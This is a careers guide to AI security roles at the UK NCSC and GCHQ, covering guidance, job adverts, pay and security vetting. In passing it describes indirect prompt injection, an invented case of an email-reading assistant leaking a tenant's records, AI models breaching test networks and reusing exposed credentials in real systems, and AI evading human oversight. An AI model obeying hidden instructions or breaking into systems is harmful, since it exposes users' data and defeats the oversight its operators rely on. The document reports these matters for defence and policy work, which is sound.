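# The UK NCSC and GCHQ as a career route into AI security policy

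## What the NCSC and GCHQ do on AI security

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) leads the UK government's work on cyber security. It is part of GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters), the country's intelligence, cyber and security agency. GCHQ's older work is signals intelligence, which means collecting and analysing communications and other electronic signals. Most of GCHQ's work is secret, but the NCSC does much of its work in public. It publishes advice, warns organisations of threats and helps the victims of serious attacks. Between September 2025 and August 2026, its incident team received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant, according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026).

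AI security means protecting AI systems from attack, defending against attackers who use AI, and using AI for defence. The NCSC works on all three. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a separate government body, also works in this field, testing advanced AI models and researching their risks. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AI security policy here means the guidance, standards, laws and government decisions on the subject. It comes partly from these two bodies and partly from ministers and their departments.

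The NCSC is the UK's national technical authority for cyber security, so the government treats its technical advice on the subject as definitive. That includes advice on how a department can safely connect an AI product to its records, or how a new model changes the risk to hospitals. The NCSC cannot make law and does not regulate, so it cannot fine a company for ignoring its guidance or stop a developer from releasing a model. Its advice has more effect when other bodies adopt it. For example, sector regulators can inspect energy or water companies against the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, a list of security outcomes that operators of essential services should achieve.

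### The 2023 guidelines

The *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published on 27 November 2023, are a good example of how technical advice becomes policy. At the start of that month, the UK had hosted the first AI Safety Summit, where governments and companies stressed that developers should make AI "secure by design", a phrase that did not commit anyone to specific measures. In the guidelines, the NCSC and its partners set out what a developer would have to do.

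The NCSC led the drafting of the guidelines together with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with help from industry experts and other countries' agencies. Published counts of the signatories differ, mostly because some count organisations and others count countries. *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI* (Claire W, 2023) lists the NCSC, CISA and 21 partners, a total of 23 organisations, and CISA gives the same total. The NCSC's press release of the same day, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, gives 18 countries. Both figures are correct, but the press release omits Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs from its list, so the names there add up to 22.

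The agencies wrote mainly for "providers", meaning organisations that build AI systems, whether on a model they host themselves or on one they reach through another company's interface. They also urged managers, data scientists and the people who own an organisation's risks to read the text. It applies to machine learning systems of every kind, not only to the most advanced models. The advice follows the life of a system through four stages, each with recommendations such as these:

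- Secure design: a provider that imports a model from elsewhere should treat the file as untrusted code, scan it and run it in isolation, because a tampered model can let an attacker run commands on the provider's machines.
- Secure development: the provider should document each model's training data, intended scope, guardrails and likely ways of failing.
- Secure deployment: as soon as training ends, the provider should compute and share a cryptographic hash of the model, a short fingerprint that lets users check that nobody has altered it.
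- Secure operation and maintenance: after release, the provider should keep logging and monitoring the system, manage its updates and share information about problems.

Much of this is ordinary security engineering applied to a new kind of software. The part closest to policy is about who should be responsible for security. The agencies reasoned that users can seldom see enough of an AI system to judge its risks, particularly when it contains components from several companies. They therefore asked the providers of those components to take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, and to tell users plainly about any risk the providers could not remove. Legislators also decide who should bear this kind of burden, but here officials decided first, in a document that did not need any parliament's approval.

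The style of the guidelines also helped. Most recommendations describe what a competent provider does, such as "You treat logs as sensitive data", and an auditor or a standards committee can turn a sentence like that into a requirement with little rewriting. The NCSC also has its own policy staff, such as Claire W, who introduced the guidelines on its website and signed as a member of "NCSC Cyber Policy". Their work includes getting technical text agreed with other governments and explaining it to people who will never read the code.

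### From guidance to standard

The NCSC had written its own *Principles for the Security of Machine Learning* before the 2023 guidelines, which have since had two successors. In a 2026 interview with Powell for BCS, the UK's professional body for IT, the NCSC's technical director for security of AI research called the principles one of the world's first pieces of guidance on securing AI. (The interview gives her name only as Kate. Many NCSC staff publish under a first name or a first name and initial, which matters for anyone who hopes to build a public reputation.) Both the principles and the guidelines were voluntary, although the signatures of 23 organisations made the guidelines harder to ignore. The guidelines refer readers to the principles for detail on choosing a model's design.

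In January 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that then ran AI policy, published a code of practice for the cyber security of AI, with the NCSC as its technical adviser. The code was also voluntary, but it set out what the government expected from developers and from the organisations that use their systems. DSIT intended from the start that it would become the basis of an international standard.

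That standard is ETSI EN 304 223, which sets baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems. ETSI, a European standards organisation with members from industry and government, published it in 2026. Kate told Powell that UK government departments, with the NCSC's support, were instrumental in convening and shaping it. Formally, though, the text belongs to ETSI, whose members had to agree to it. A standard of this kind is voluntary for a company until a customer writes it into a contract, or a government or regulator makes it a condition of something the company wants to do.

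The NCSC's control over the wording fell at each step after the first, while the text gained more practical effect. The final step, legislation, is outside the NCSC's control altogether. For example, ministers said in the Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026) that they would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with essential services such as hospitals and utilities, to cover risks from AI. These include loss of control, where an autonomous system evades human oversight. Ministers will work out the details with parliamentarians, the operators who would have to comply, and technical experts, who are likely to include NCSC staff. The NCSC would suit someone who wants to define what a secure AI system looks like, but the departments that write bills are a better fit for someone who wants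 to decide whether companies must build to that standard.

### Who tests the models

AISI was set up to examine the models themselves, which is how Kate described the division of labour to Powell. Within government, AISI is largely responsible for AI safety testing. The NCSC takes part where the work overlaps with its role as national technical authority, mainly on models capable of cyber attacks and on how well a model's guardrails (the measures meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests) withstand attempts to get around them. AISI also measures what models can do in chemistry and biology, and how well they carry out long tasks on their own. An applicant whose main interest is biological misuse, or whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, will find little of that work at the NCSC.

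Kate also said that testing has limits, because a test environment always differs from real use and nobody can check every capability of an AI system in the way that engineers check traditional software. She thought this strengthened the case for secure design, in which engineers build the surrounding system to contain the failures that testers inevitably miss. While AISI's staff try to find out what a model can do, the NCSC's staff work out what an organisation should do given that those findings will be incomplete.

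The NCSC and AISI often publish alongside each other. In April 2026, the government wrote to business leaders about AI-enabled attacks and cited AISI's analysis of new models (Wired-Gov, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026). Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, wrote separately in the *Financial Times* to urge organisations to raise their security baselines. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a post the two bodies wrote together on how defenders can use AI, including to harden systems and detect threats.

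### The work of 2026

Four pieces of work from 2026 give a fair idea of what NCSC staff do on AI, and of how different their jobs are.

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* forecasts the threat up to 2028. It is the work of NCSC Assessment, a team of analysts who combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources to inform policy. Each expression of likelihood they use corresponds to a range on a scale shared by analysts across government, as the NCSC explained in its previous assessment, from 2025. "Highly likely" means a chance of roughly 80 to 90 per cent, and "almost certain" means 95 per cent or more.

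The NCSC used the same vocabulary in its annual review of 3 November 2026. Constantin reports its judgements that, in the years to 2028, ransomware attackers are highly likely to use AI-powered malware against critical national infrastructure, and China, Russia and other states are highly likely to use AI routinely in cyber operations. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the infrastructure warning as "likely", a lower band on the scale. The NCSC also judged that AI would not transform what attackers want. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, describes the change as one in the speed, scale and efficiency of their operations. Making these judgements is work for intelligence analysts, who need enough technical knowledge to question a specialist, but the core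 skill is weighing unreliable sources and writing a short, calibrated sentence that a minister can act on.

Research staff do different work. In October 2026 the NCSC added a chapter on AI to its research problem book, a public collection of questions it would like researchers to work on. In the introduction, Paul J and Brad A begin by observing that the newest models are changing what both attackers and defenders can do. In her interview, Kate said the open problem that worries her most is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, document or web page that an AI system will later read. Large language models do not reliably separate data from instructions, so the system may follow the hidden instructions. Developers can filter inputs, or keep the agents that read untrusted material away from those with powerful permissions, but these measures reduce the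 risk without removing its cause. Kate also pointed out that there is no agreed way to record where a model and its training data came from.

In a September post, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an AI agent breaks something on the target's network, but a defender who uses one on a hospital's systems has to keep the hospital running. The NCSC is trying to narrow that gap through Cyber Shield, a programme it launched with DSIT. Futurescot describes it as a national effort to use frontier AI to identify and respond to cyber risks at speed and scale. This kind of work needs machine learning researchers, security engineers, and people who can frame a problem so that a university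 or company can make progress on it without seeing classified material.

The NCSC's post of 1 December is the fastest example of its partnership with AISI, as it came out on the day AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest "cyber range", a simulated company network on which models practise attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that AISI built its recent ranges in consultation with the NCSC. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build Zero Energy and that the NCSC reviewed its design. Although the network had no deliberately planted weakness, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol,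 failed every time.

The same day, the NCSC published Peter Haigh's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which set out what organisations should do. The evidence had limits, since AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a configuration error had given the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) recounts that the NCSC cautioned against concluding that AI can now reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that fall short of Cyber Essentials, the government's scheme of basic controls. It expected openly available models to reach comparable ability during 2027.

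The advice that followed was for organisations to take systems off the internet where they can, patch the rest within hours rather than days, remove old systems that they cannot monitor, and treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Earlier in the year Kate had told Powell that AI was making attackers faster but had not yet made attacks materially more sophisticated. The December result does not refute her, because she was describing real attacks and AISI was testing what models can do, but it suggests that her description may not hold for long. Technical advisers handle a day like this. Some need enough experience of offensive security to judge whether a test network is realistic, and others must be able to turn a long technical report into instructions that an overstretched IT manager will follow.

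The newest strand deals with AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little human supervision, and what happens when they go wrong. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026 models built by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got into real systems during security tests, mostly by simple methods such as reusing exposed credentials. In October the Cabinet Office announced that the NCSC and AISI were examining how the government should respond to incidents involving agents. Officials fear that a major incident could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments normally plan for. The government will also look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, so that others can learn from them before anyone is harmed.

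There is no settled method for any of this. Incident responders know how to contain a human intruder, but they may have to work out from scratch how to stop an AI agent that acts on many networks at once, and whom to call at the company that made it. The work needs incident responders, AISI's specialists in model behaviour, people who can plan and run emergency exercises, and policy officials who can tell ministers which gaps need new law and which need only a better plan.

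## Which jobs involve AI security, and what they pay

GCHQ recruits for the NCSC, and in the summer of 2026 it advertised at least nine NCSC posts that mentioned AI. The last closed on 2 September, but they may indicate what GCHQ will recruit for next. Most were technical. Two involved working with regulators and government departments, and these come closest to AI security policy.

Vacancies appear on GCHQ's careers site and on Civil Service Jobs, the government's recruitment site. According to the NCSC's *Careers* page of January 2025, applicants should search Civil Service Jobs under "Government Communications Headquarters", because the NCSC is not a separate employer.

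### Research and security architecture

The NCSC's AI researchers work across all areas of AI security, according to 2B Security Forum's conference profile *Ms. Jessica Knight, Researcher at the National Cyber Security Centre, UK*. Knight has a background in mathematics and is interested in formal guarantees, or proofs that a model has a particular security property.

The research post in the 2026 adverts, GCHQ's *NCSC Cyber Physical AI Researcher*, is more applied. It is based in Manchester and covers cyber-physical systems, in which computers control equipment such as pumps, power stations or railway signals. The researcher studies how AI could make these systems more resilient, how attackers could use it against them, and what operators need to do to use it safely. At the sift, when recruiters score written applications, candidates had to show curiosity about how technology works and proficiency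 in AI, information assurance (protecting information and the systems that hold it) or a related skill. GCHQ welcomed a science or engineering degree but did not require one, and also accepted expertise gained at work.

A researcher in this post would influence policy indirectly. Their findings might change what the NCSC tells a water company to do, but other people would usually write the guidance, and a third group would decide whether a regulator should enforce it.

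GCHQ's *NCSC AI Security Architect* job, also in Manchester, is closer to the guidance. The architect researches how to design secure systems around AI, but does not build or secure the models themselves. This includes working out what an AI agent should have permission to do, how it should prove its identity to other software, and how to connect it safely to a company's cloud services. Kate argued for this kind of secure design in her BCS interview.

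The architect also helps to develop NCSC guidance on adopting generative AI safely. For a technical person who wants to affect policy, this is the most promising of the specialist posts, given how NCSC guidance can grow into a standard. But candidates had to be security specialists already. GCHQ asked for evidence that they had:

- applied specialist security skills to a customer's problem
- understood how vulnerabilities arise, how people find them and how attackers exploit them
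- developed or supported systems that use modern technologies.

### Building and evaluating AI systems

GCHQ's largest AI campaign of the summer was for "AI technologists" at four levels, in London and Manchester. They build AI agents and other software, test the security of AI systems, and apply AI to jobs such as detecting threats and analysing malware. GCHQ set no formal qualification requirements at any level, but it did want evidence of technical work:

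- GCHQ's *NCSC AI Technologist Ref. 3813* is the entry-level post. Candidates needed basic experience of developing and using AI, which could come from a job, a course or personal projects.
- GCHQ's *NCSC Senior AI Technologist* is for people who have already achieved something useful with AI in a small team. Security testing and assurance of AI systems are among its specialisms.
- For GCHQ's *NCSC AI Technologist Lead*, candidates also had to have led technical teams, set project goals and mentored staff.
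- For GCHQ's *NCSC Senior AI Technologist Lead*, they had to have set strategy for large teams, run complex and urgent projects, and made technical trade-offs that affected more than one team.

All four posts call for a background in at least one of software development, systems architecture, or technical research and analysis. For the two lead posts, GCHQ preferred candidates with two of these.

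Some posts are much closer to policy than others. An AI Technologist Lead may help develop guidance, and a Senior AI Technologist Lead may advise public bodies and technology companies and help shape technical strategy. Someone in a junior post might spend most of the week writing code for the NCSC's own use. The posts cover many teams and support GCHQ's missions as well as the NCSC's, so a successful applicant could end up automating internal work rather than securing AI systems. Applicants may want to ask at interview which team has the vacancy and who uses its work.

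GCHQ also hires data scientists outside the NCSC. The duties in Jobsgopublic's *Senior Data Scientist*, a GCHQ post from spring 2026, include informing policy and strategy decisions, but the job is building and adapting models. The word "policy" in an advert does not necessarily mean that the job is policy work.

### Advising organisations and shaping policy

The job that best matches AI security policy is GCHQ's *NCSC Cyber Consultant*. The consultants work in the NCSC's National Resilience Directorate, which helps organisations across the UK withstand cyber attacks. GCHQ was recruiting them specifically to help the country prepare for AI-powered attacks and adopt AI securely.

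A consultant may help the regulators of critical national infrastructure, such as energy and water, use the Cyber Assessment Framework. Some may contribute to new cyber resilience laws and regulations with the departments responsible. Others collect data on how resilient organisations are, so that government can see where its measures are working. Consultants can tell the officials drafting a bill what is technically feasible or which risk they have missed, but they do not decide what goes into it.

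To pass the sift, candidates had to show that they had managed relationships within their organisation and with government and industry, and had worked on fast, high-stakes projects where the problem was new or unclear. Neither criterion was technical, so a civil servant who had handled a crisis could meet both, as could someone from a regulator or a trade body. But GCHQ "strongly preferred" knowledge of cyber security or AI, and particularly valued people who had used it to influence an organisation, a regulator or national resilience. If many people apply, a generalist who knows neither subject would probably struggle against candidates who know something about them.

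GCHQ's *NCSC Cyber Officer Ref. 3810* is the more junior post. The officer helps to shape "policy, guidance and operational approaches", and candidates needed experience of supporting relationships and urgent projects rather than running them. GCHQ offered training for both posts. The officer job is the more realistic target for someone early in a policy career, and it involves working with much the same regulators, departments and companies.

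Both jobs include work outside AI policy. An officer or consultant might spend one month on AI agents and the next on a water company's old control systems. GCHQ did not name the NCSC's Cyber Policy team in any of these adverts.

### Strategy, communications and international posts

Other NCSC posts also suit people without a technical background, but in the following four GCHQ did not mention AI among the duties:

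- GCHQ's *NCSC Economy and Society Cyber Resilience Lead* (closed 18 August 2026) works with businesses, charities and universities, and informs other departments' policies on cyber resilience. Candidates needed experience in cyber security or operational resilience, and in managing relationships.
- GCHQ's *NCSC Strategic Planning & Speakers Engagement Manager* (closed 20 April 2026) manages the chief executive's speaking invitations and coordinates announcements with Number 10, the prime minister's office. It asks for communications experience and political judgement.
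- GCHQ's *NCSC Senior Communications Officer* (closed 24 June 2026) is a job for an experienced press officer, journalist or public relations specialist.
- GCHQ's *NCSC Deputy Head of Strategic Engagement* (advertised in May 2025) involved coordinating the NCSC's responses to consultations on critical infrastructure and briefing senior officials. GCHQ said that candidates did not need to be cyber experts.

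AI may well come up in all of these jobs, given how much of the NCSC's public work is now about it. The resilience lead and the deputy head of strategic engagement have some influence on policy through other departments. The communications jobs affect how the NCSC presents its advice more than what it advises.

Government experience can count for as much as subject knowledge. When GCHQ advertised for a cyber consultant in the NCSC's Government Team in April 2025, it wanted people who had briefed ministers and senior officials in person and in writing. A policy official with that experience who learns enough about AI security to explain a prompt injection attack correctly would have a good case for a consultant post.

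International policy work is harder to enter. GCHQ's *NCSC International Technical Director* helps develop memorandums of understanding, which are formal but usually non-binding agreements, with foreign partners. The director travels often, may move abroad for about two years after the first 12 months, and might cover several technical topics, including the design of secure AI systems. GCHQ wanted at least five years of practical cyber security experience, deep technical expertise and experience of leading a technical team, and it preferred candidates who already had a security clearance.

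### What the jobs pay

The table gives the starting salaries for the nine posts whose 2026 adverts mention AI. Each figure includes a "concessionary payment" of £2,758 or £3,144, a fixed sum that GCHQ adds to basic pay. Jobs in London also come with a £6,250 allowance.

| Post | Starting salary | Possible skills payment | Location | Closed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Technologist | £37,892 | £5,000 to over £44,000 | London or Manchester | 2 September |
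| Senior AI Technologist | £45,841 | £5,000 to over £44,000 | London or Manchester | 2 September |
| AI Technologist Lead | £53,000 | £5,000 to over £44,000 | London or Manchester | 2 September |
| Senior AI Technologist Lead | £68,745 | £5,000 to over £44,000 | London or Manchester | 2 September |
| Cyber Physical AI Researcher | £45,841 | From £4,738 | Manchester | 24 August |
| AI Security Architect | £55,758 | £15,757, rising to £33,448 | Manchester | 16 July |
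| Cyber Officer | £45,841 | £5,460 to over £25,116 | London or Manchester | 2 September |
| Cyber Consultant | £55,758 | £5,460 to over £25,116 | London or Manchester | 2 September |
| International Technical Director | £71,889 | From £6,552 | London, Cheltenham or Manchester | 4 August |

The skills payment makes the largest difference to earnings. It is an annual sum for technical skills, which GCHQ assesses during selection, usually at interview, so applicants can't count on it before then. The Level 2 payment of £15,757 raises the architect's salary from £55,758 to £71,515, and reaching Level 3 later would raise it to £89,206.

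A Senior AI Technologist Lead in London receives £74,995 in salary and allowance. The smallest skills payment, £5,000, would raise that to £79,995, and a payment of £44,000 would raise it to £118,995. In Manchester, the same payments would bring the total to £73,745 and £112,745. These ranges are so wide that the top figure is a poor guide to what a particular applicant would earn. The range of skills payments is the same for all four levels of AI technologist, but few people in the entry-level post seem likely to receive anything near £44,000.

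The payment may not be permanent either. In an April 2026 advert for a senior data scientist, GCHQ required staff to have their skills revalidated every three years. Anyone moving from a technical post into management or policy may want to ask whether they would keep the payment.

The two lead technologist adverts may also contain a mistake, and the true starting pay may be about £3,000 higher than the table shows. GCHQ described their salaries of £53,000 and £68,745 as including the concessionary payment. But GCHQ (2026) advertised business change posts in September at exactly those salaries, with the concessionary payment on top. Adding it gives £55,758 and £71,889, which match the salaries of the architect and the International Technical Director. A candidate should ask GCHQ to confirm the starting pay before accepting.

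It is safest for people in policy-facing jobs to assume they will get no skills payment. Without one, a Cyber Consultant would earn £55,758 in Manchester or £62,008 in London, and a Cyber Officer £45,841 or £52,091. An architect on the same starting salary as the consultant would earn 28 per cent more with the Level 2 payment. Consultants with technical skills in information assurance or a related field can also qualify for payments, so policy specialists have a financial reason to learn some technical skills.

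GCHQ also puts £16,153 a year towards a consultant's Civil Service pension, a defined benefit scheme that pays a set retirement income that doesn't depend on investments. Staff get 25 days of annual leave, rising to 30 after five years, plus 10.5 days of public and privilege holidays.

### Location and time in the office

Much of this work involves classified material, which limits where staff can do it. All four AI technologist posts and the senior data scientist post require staff to spend 80 per cent of their time in the office, or four days in a five-day week. For the data scientist, the fifth day is for a mixture of learning and working from home. Some jobs, such as GCHQ's *Intelligence Data Analyst Ref. 3782*, which closed in July 2026, are fully office-based.

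Some Cyber Officers and Consultants have to spend at least half the week at a partner organisation's site. That could help someone who wants to learn how a regulator or department works, but it may also mean a second commute.

GCHQ does not pay relocation costs for any of the nine posts, and it expects staff to live within commuting distance. The architect and the cyber-physical researcher must work in Manchester, so someone settled in London would have to move at their own expense. Both policy-facing posts can be based in London, although the £6,250 allowance may not cover the difference in rent.

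### Student, graduate and apprentice schemes

Recent graduates can apply for the entry-level AI Technologist post, since GCHQ accepts experience from study and personal projects. The post pays more than the £30,000 offered in GCHQ's *Graduate Careers* listing, which ran until 6 November 2026. That listing covers graduate roles in languages, analysis, mathematics and project management, with regular campaigns for technology jobs, and accepts any degree subject. None of these roles is specifically in AI security policy, but they can provide the clearance and experience needed to move into it later.

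The student and apprentice schemes mostly lead towards technical work. Several recruited in 2026, and they close many months before they start:

- The Summer Intelligence Internship with GCHQ runs from 5 July to 3 September 2027. Applications opened on 24 August 2026. According to Gradcracker's *Summer Intelligence Internships with GCHQ or MI5 (Register your interest)*, it is only for students in their penultimate or final year who are from an ethnic minority and a socially or economically disadvantaged background.
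- GCHQ's *Maths and Cryptography Internship* is a nine-week placement in summer 2027 for undergraduates who are mainly studying mathematics and will have finished two taught years.
- GCHQ's *Cyber Insights Summer School (CISS)* pays £300 a week for ten weeks of teaching in Lancashire in 2027, but applications had closed by September 2026. For the 2026 course, Uptree's *Cyber Insights Summer School* asked for students of science, technology, engineering or mathematics with a basic grasp of a programming language.
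- Uptree's *Cyber Practitioner Development Programme* is open to people with GCSE passes in maths and English. It closed on 19 January 2026 for a start in Lancashire a year later.

The CyberFirst bursary, which includes summer placements in government or industry, took applications from 15 September to 17 November 2025, according to GCHQ. CyberFirst has also offered a three-year degree apprenticeship in cyber security, which GCHQ advertised in October 2024 as a chance to work with both GCHQ and the NCSC. Applicants would need to check whether each scheme has a new round.

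Apprentices and graduates who join GCHQ as employees need Developed Vetting, the same clearance as other staff. In January 2025, GCHQ also required it for an 18-month cyber training course. Summer students at GCHQ should be prepared for it too, while a bursary student on a placement with a company may need a lower clearance or none. Each scheme's organiser can confirm the level and how early the checks must begin.

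People who already work in industry can also join the NCSC on secondment through Industry 100, in which companies lend it staff, usually part time, and continue to pay them. Secondees can try the work without resigning or taking a pay cut, but they need an employer willing to give up some of their time. They do not become GCHQ employees, so they should ask the NCSC which clearance a placement needs. They should also ask which teams want people with AI experience. Technologists who are not ready for a job or a secondment can join GCHQ's Tech Talent Network, which offers events and job alerts in their field.

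## How to apply and pass Developed Vetting

GCHQ recruiters first decide whether a candidate can do the job, using an application form, an online test, a sift and an interview. Candidates who pass receive a conditional offer. Vetting officers then decide whether to trust them with secrets. The offer becomes final only if the officers grant Developed Vetting (DV) and the candidate passes any other checks. For the AI Security Architect post, GCHQ told applicants to expect the whole process to take around six to nine months.

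### Who can apply

Applicants must be British citizens, but they can also hold another nationality. According to GCHQ's *How to Apply*, they can apply from age 17 but cannot start work before they turn 18. GCHQ has dropped its rule on parents' nationality, so a British citizen whose parents are both foreign nationals can now apply.

Applicants also usually need to have lived in the UK for seven of the last ten years. An applicant who spent two of those years on a master's degree in the United States would meet this rule, but one who spent four years at an AI company in San Francisco would fall a year short. The common exceptions are for people who studied abroad, lived overseas with their parents or served in the armed forces, so they don't cover working abroad for a company. But GCHQ assesses each case individually, so the second applicant should ask the recruitment team before ruling themselves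 out. Anyone who has lived abroad will need references for that time.

GCHQ's seven-year residence rule applies to jobs at GCHQ and the NCSC, but some other official pages give ten years for jobs that need DV. In November 2024, for example, HMGCC (His Majesty's Government Communications Centre) wanted applicants who had lived mainly in the UK for the last ten years, and it also had a rule on parents' nationality. Despite the similar name, HMGCC is a separate employer, which develops technology for national security.

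Applicants must be in the UK when they start the application. In the architect advert, GCHQ told people living overseas to wait until they were visiting the UK, and warned that applying from abroad would affect its ability to take their application forward. GCHQ also strongly advises applicants not to book new travel to Russia, Belarus, China (including Hong Kong), North Korea or Iran, change planes there or use airlines those countries own, because such trips can affect vetting. Anyone who has already booked such a trip should tell the recruitment team.

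### The application form and online test

Candidates register on GCHQ's website, give details about their skills, experience and immediate family, and fill in the application form. GCHQ recommends setting up a separate email address that doesn't contain a name or date of birth. Applying early is best, because GCHQ may bring the closing date forward once it has enough applications.

Applicants for the architect post then took a situational judgement test, rating how appropriate different responses to short scenarios would be. The test covers qualities GCHQ wants in all its staff. Anyone who scores below the pass mark goes no further, however good their technical record. GCHQ gives feedback only to people who reach an interview or assessment, so applicants who fail the test won't learn why. GCHQ's published list of competencies, such as working collaboratively and making effective decisions,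 is probably the best guide to what it wants.

### The sift

An impressive CV can fail at the sift if it gives no evidence for one of the advert's criteria. One criterion for the architect post was experience of "applying specialist technical security capabilities to help solve customer security problems".

"I have advised many clients on AI security" is a weak answer because a recruiter can't tell from it what the candidate did or whether it worked. A better answer, to take an invented example, might describe a housing association that wanted an AI assistant to read tenants' emails and look up their records. The candidate sent the assistant a test email with hidden instructions, and it revealed another tenant's details. They then redesigned the system so that the part reading emails couldn't access the records, and a member of staff had to approve each lookup. When they repeated the attack,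 it failed. This answer covers the customer, the problem, the specialist skill and the result.

The same approach works for the policy-facing posts. A candidate for the Cyber Consultant job, who had to show that they could manage relationships with government and industry, might describe a dispute between a regulator and two companies over how to report cyber attacks. They would need to explain what each side wanted, what they themselves proposed, and what everyone eventually accepted. A candidate who writes "we" throughout can easily fail to make their own part clear.

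Applicants can use AI to improve their phrasing or formatting, or to practise interview questions, but the experience they describe must be their own. GCHQ may withdraw an application if it finds that someone has passed off AI-generated examples or another person's experience as theirs. Many AI tools store what people type into them, which is a security risk, so GCHQ asks applicants not to enter its name or any personal data. This rules out pasting in a whole CV. GCHQ bans AI during online tests, interviews, written exercises and assessment centres, and may make a candidate repeat a test or interview under controlled conditions if it suspects they broke this rule.

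### The interview and conditional offer

The architect's interview was online, though candidates for some other jobs attend an assessment centre. Interviewers ask for examples of how the candidate has behaved at work and compare the answers with the competencies for the post. For the architect, these were driving innovation and change, communicating and influencing, working collaboratively, and delivering outcomes. GCHQ based its competencies closely on the Civil Service Behaviours, which departments use in recruitment, so a civil servant can reuse much of their preparation.

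Candidates should be ready to discuss everything in their application. If a consultant says they persuaded a regulator to change its approach, an interviewer may well ask what the regulator objected to and what would have happened otherwise. Someone who exaggerated their role, or let an AI tool exaggerate it, may struggle to answer.

Disabled and neurodivergent candidates can ask for adjustments, such as extra time, at any stage. GCHQ can refund reasonable travel costs for in-person appointments if candidates keep the original paper receipts.

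Successful candidates receive a conditional offer. Vetting then begins, and GCHQ expects them to have a medical. Anyone who relies on a medical device or assistive technology should mention it at this point, because GCHQ restricts some of these devices and technologies on its premises.

### What the clearance levels mean

Everyone who works for the government first goes through basic checks of their identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record. Some posts also need a formal security clearance. The table gives the three levels that matter most for jobs in AI security. It is based on the September 2024 update of *National security vetting*, the government's guide to clearance levels.

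| Clearance | Who typically needs it | Main checks | Longest time before a formal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) | People who work near public figures at risk, or have access to sites or information of value to terrorists | Security questionnaire, full criminal record, MI5 records | 10 years |
| Security Check (SC) | People with regular, unsupervised access to SECRET material | The CTC checks and a credit check | 10 years |
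| Developed Vetting (DV) | People with regular, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET material | The SC checks, a full review of finances, a detailed interview and interviews with referees | 7 years |

The review periods are shorter for some contractors. People with SC can sometimes see TOP SECRET material under supervision, but GCHQ requires DV of all its staff. In RUSI's *What is developed vetting?* (2026), Matthew Savill, a former civil servant, explains that officials need DV even if they only work alongside people who use top-secret material. This is why an NCSC press officer needs the same clearance as an intelligence analyst.

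### What happens during DV

GCHQ appears to vet its own applicants. It says that candidates will meet a vetting officer and that its own vetting team will support them after they join. The Institute for Government's *Government security vetting* attributes all national security vetting to UK Security Vetting (UKSV), part of the Cabinet Office, but UKSV's own guidance for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, calls UKSV only the "main" provider. The UKSV guidance is still useful because it describes Developed Vetting in much more detail than GCHQ does. Where the two differ, applicants should follow GCHQ. For example, UKSV recommends using a work email address, which would be a poor way to keep a GCHQ application private.

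The candidate first completes detailed questionnaires on their personal background, finances and internet use, according to the government's *DV* guidance pack (2024). Vetting staff then check government and MI5 records, credit history and the candidate's criminal record, including spent convictions, which people don't normally have to disclose to an employer. The review of finances covers what the candidate earns, owns, owes and spends, and takes account of finances shared with a spouse or partner.

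The candidate chooses referees, and vetting officers may speak to some of them in person or by telephone. GCHQ asks permission before contacting anyone. A candidate who can't think of a suitable referee can discuss it with their vetting officer.

The interview is the most personal part. UK Security Vetting says that its own interviews usually last about three hours, mostly by video call, and GCHQ's may differ. Candidates should expect questions about:

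- family, friends and relationships, including sexual history
- health, alcohol and drugs
- money
- foreign travel and connections
- political views, beliefs and hobbies
- what they do online.

*Vetting*, by the foreign intelligence agency SIS (MI6), has a similar list and adds that officers will want to hear about a candidate's early years.

Vetting officers ask personal questions to find out whether the candidate is honest and reliable, and whether anyone could bribe, blackmail or pressure them. UK Security Vetting says in *Vetting explained*, updated in October 2025, that it asks about private matters only to learn whether somebody could use them maliciously. It asks about health only where that could affect security, and it accepts that most people have debts. Civil servants may also have to show that their public posts are consistent with the Civil Service Code, which requires them to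 be impartial. Someone who has argued publicly about AI regulation should be ready to discuss what they wrote.

There is no list of automatic passes and fails, according to the Institute for Government. When past conduct raises a concern, UKSV's assessors consider how serious and frequent it was, why it happened, and what it implies about the person's trustworthiness. They also consider whether the person has been open about it and is dealing with it. For example, two applicants might each owe £10,000 on credit cards. One declares the debt and has a repayment plan, while the other leaves it off the financial questionnaire, and the credit check reveals it. The second applicant is in much more trouble because the officer now has evidence of dishonesty as well as debt.

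Hiding information is probably the most avoidable reason for failing. GCHQ warns that it may refuse clearance to someone who deliberately withholds or plays down information, and UK Security Vetting can withdraw a clearance later if it discovers a lie. UK Security Vetting also says that most of what people are embarrassed to mention has little or no security significance.

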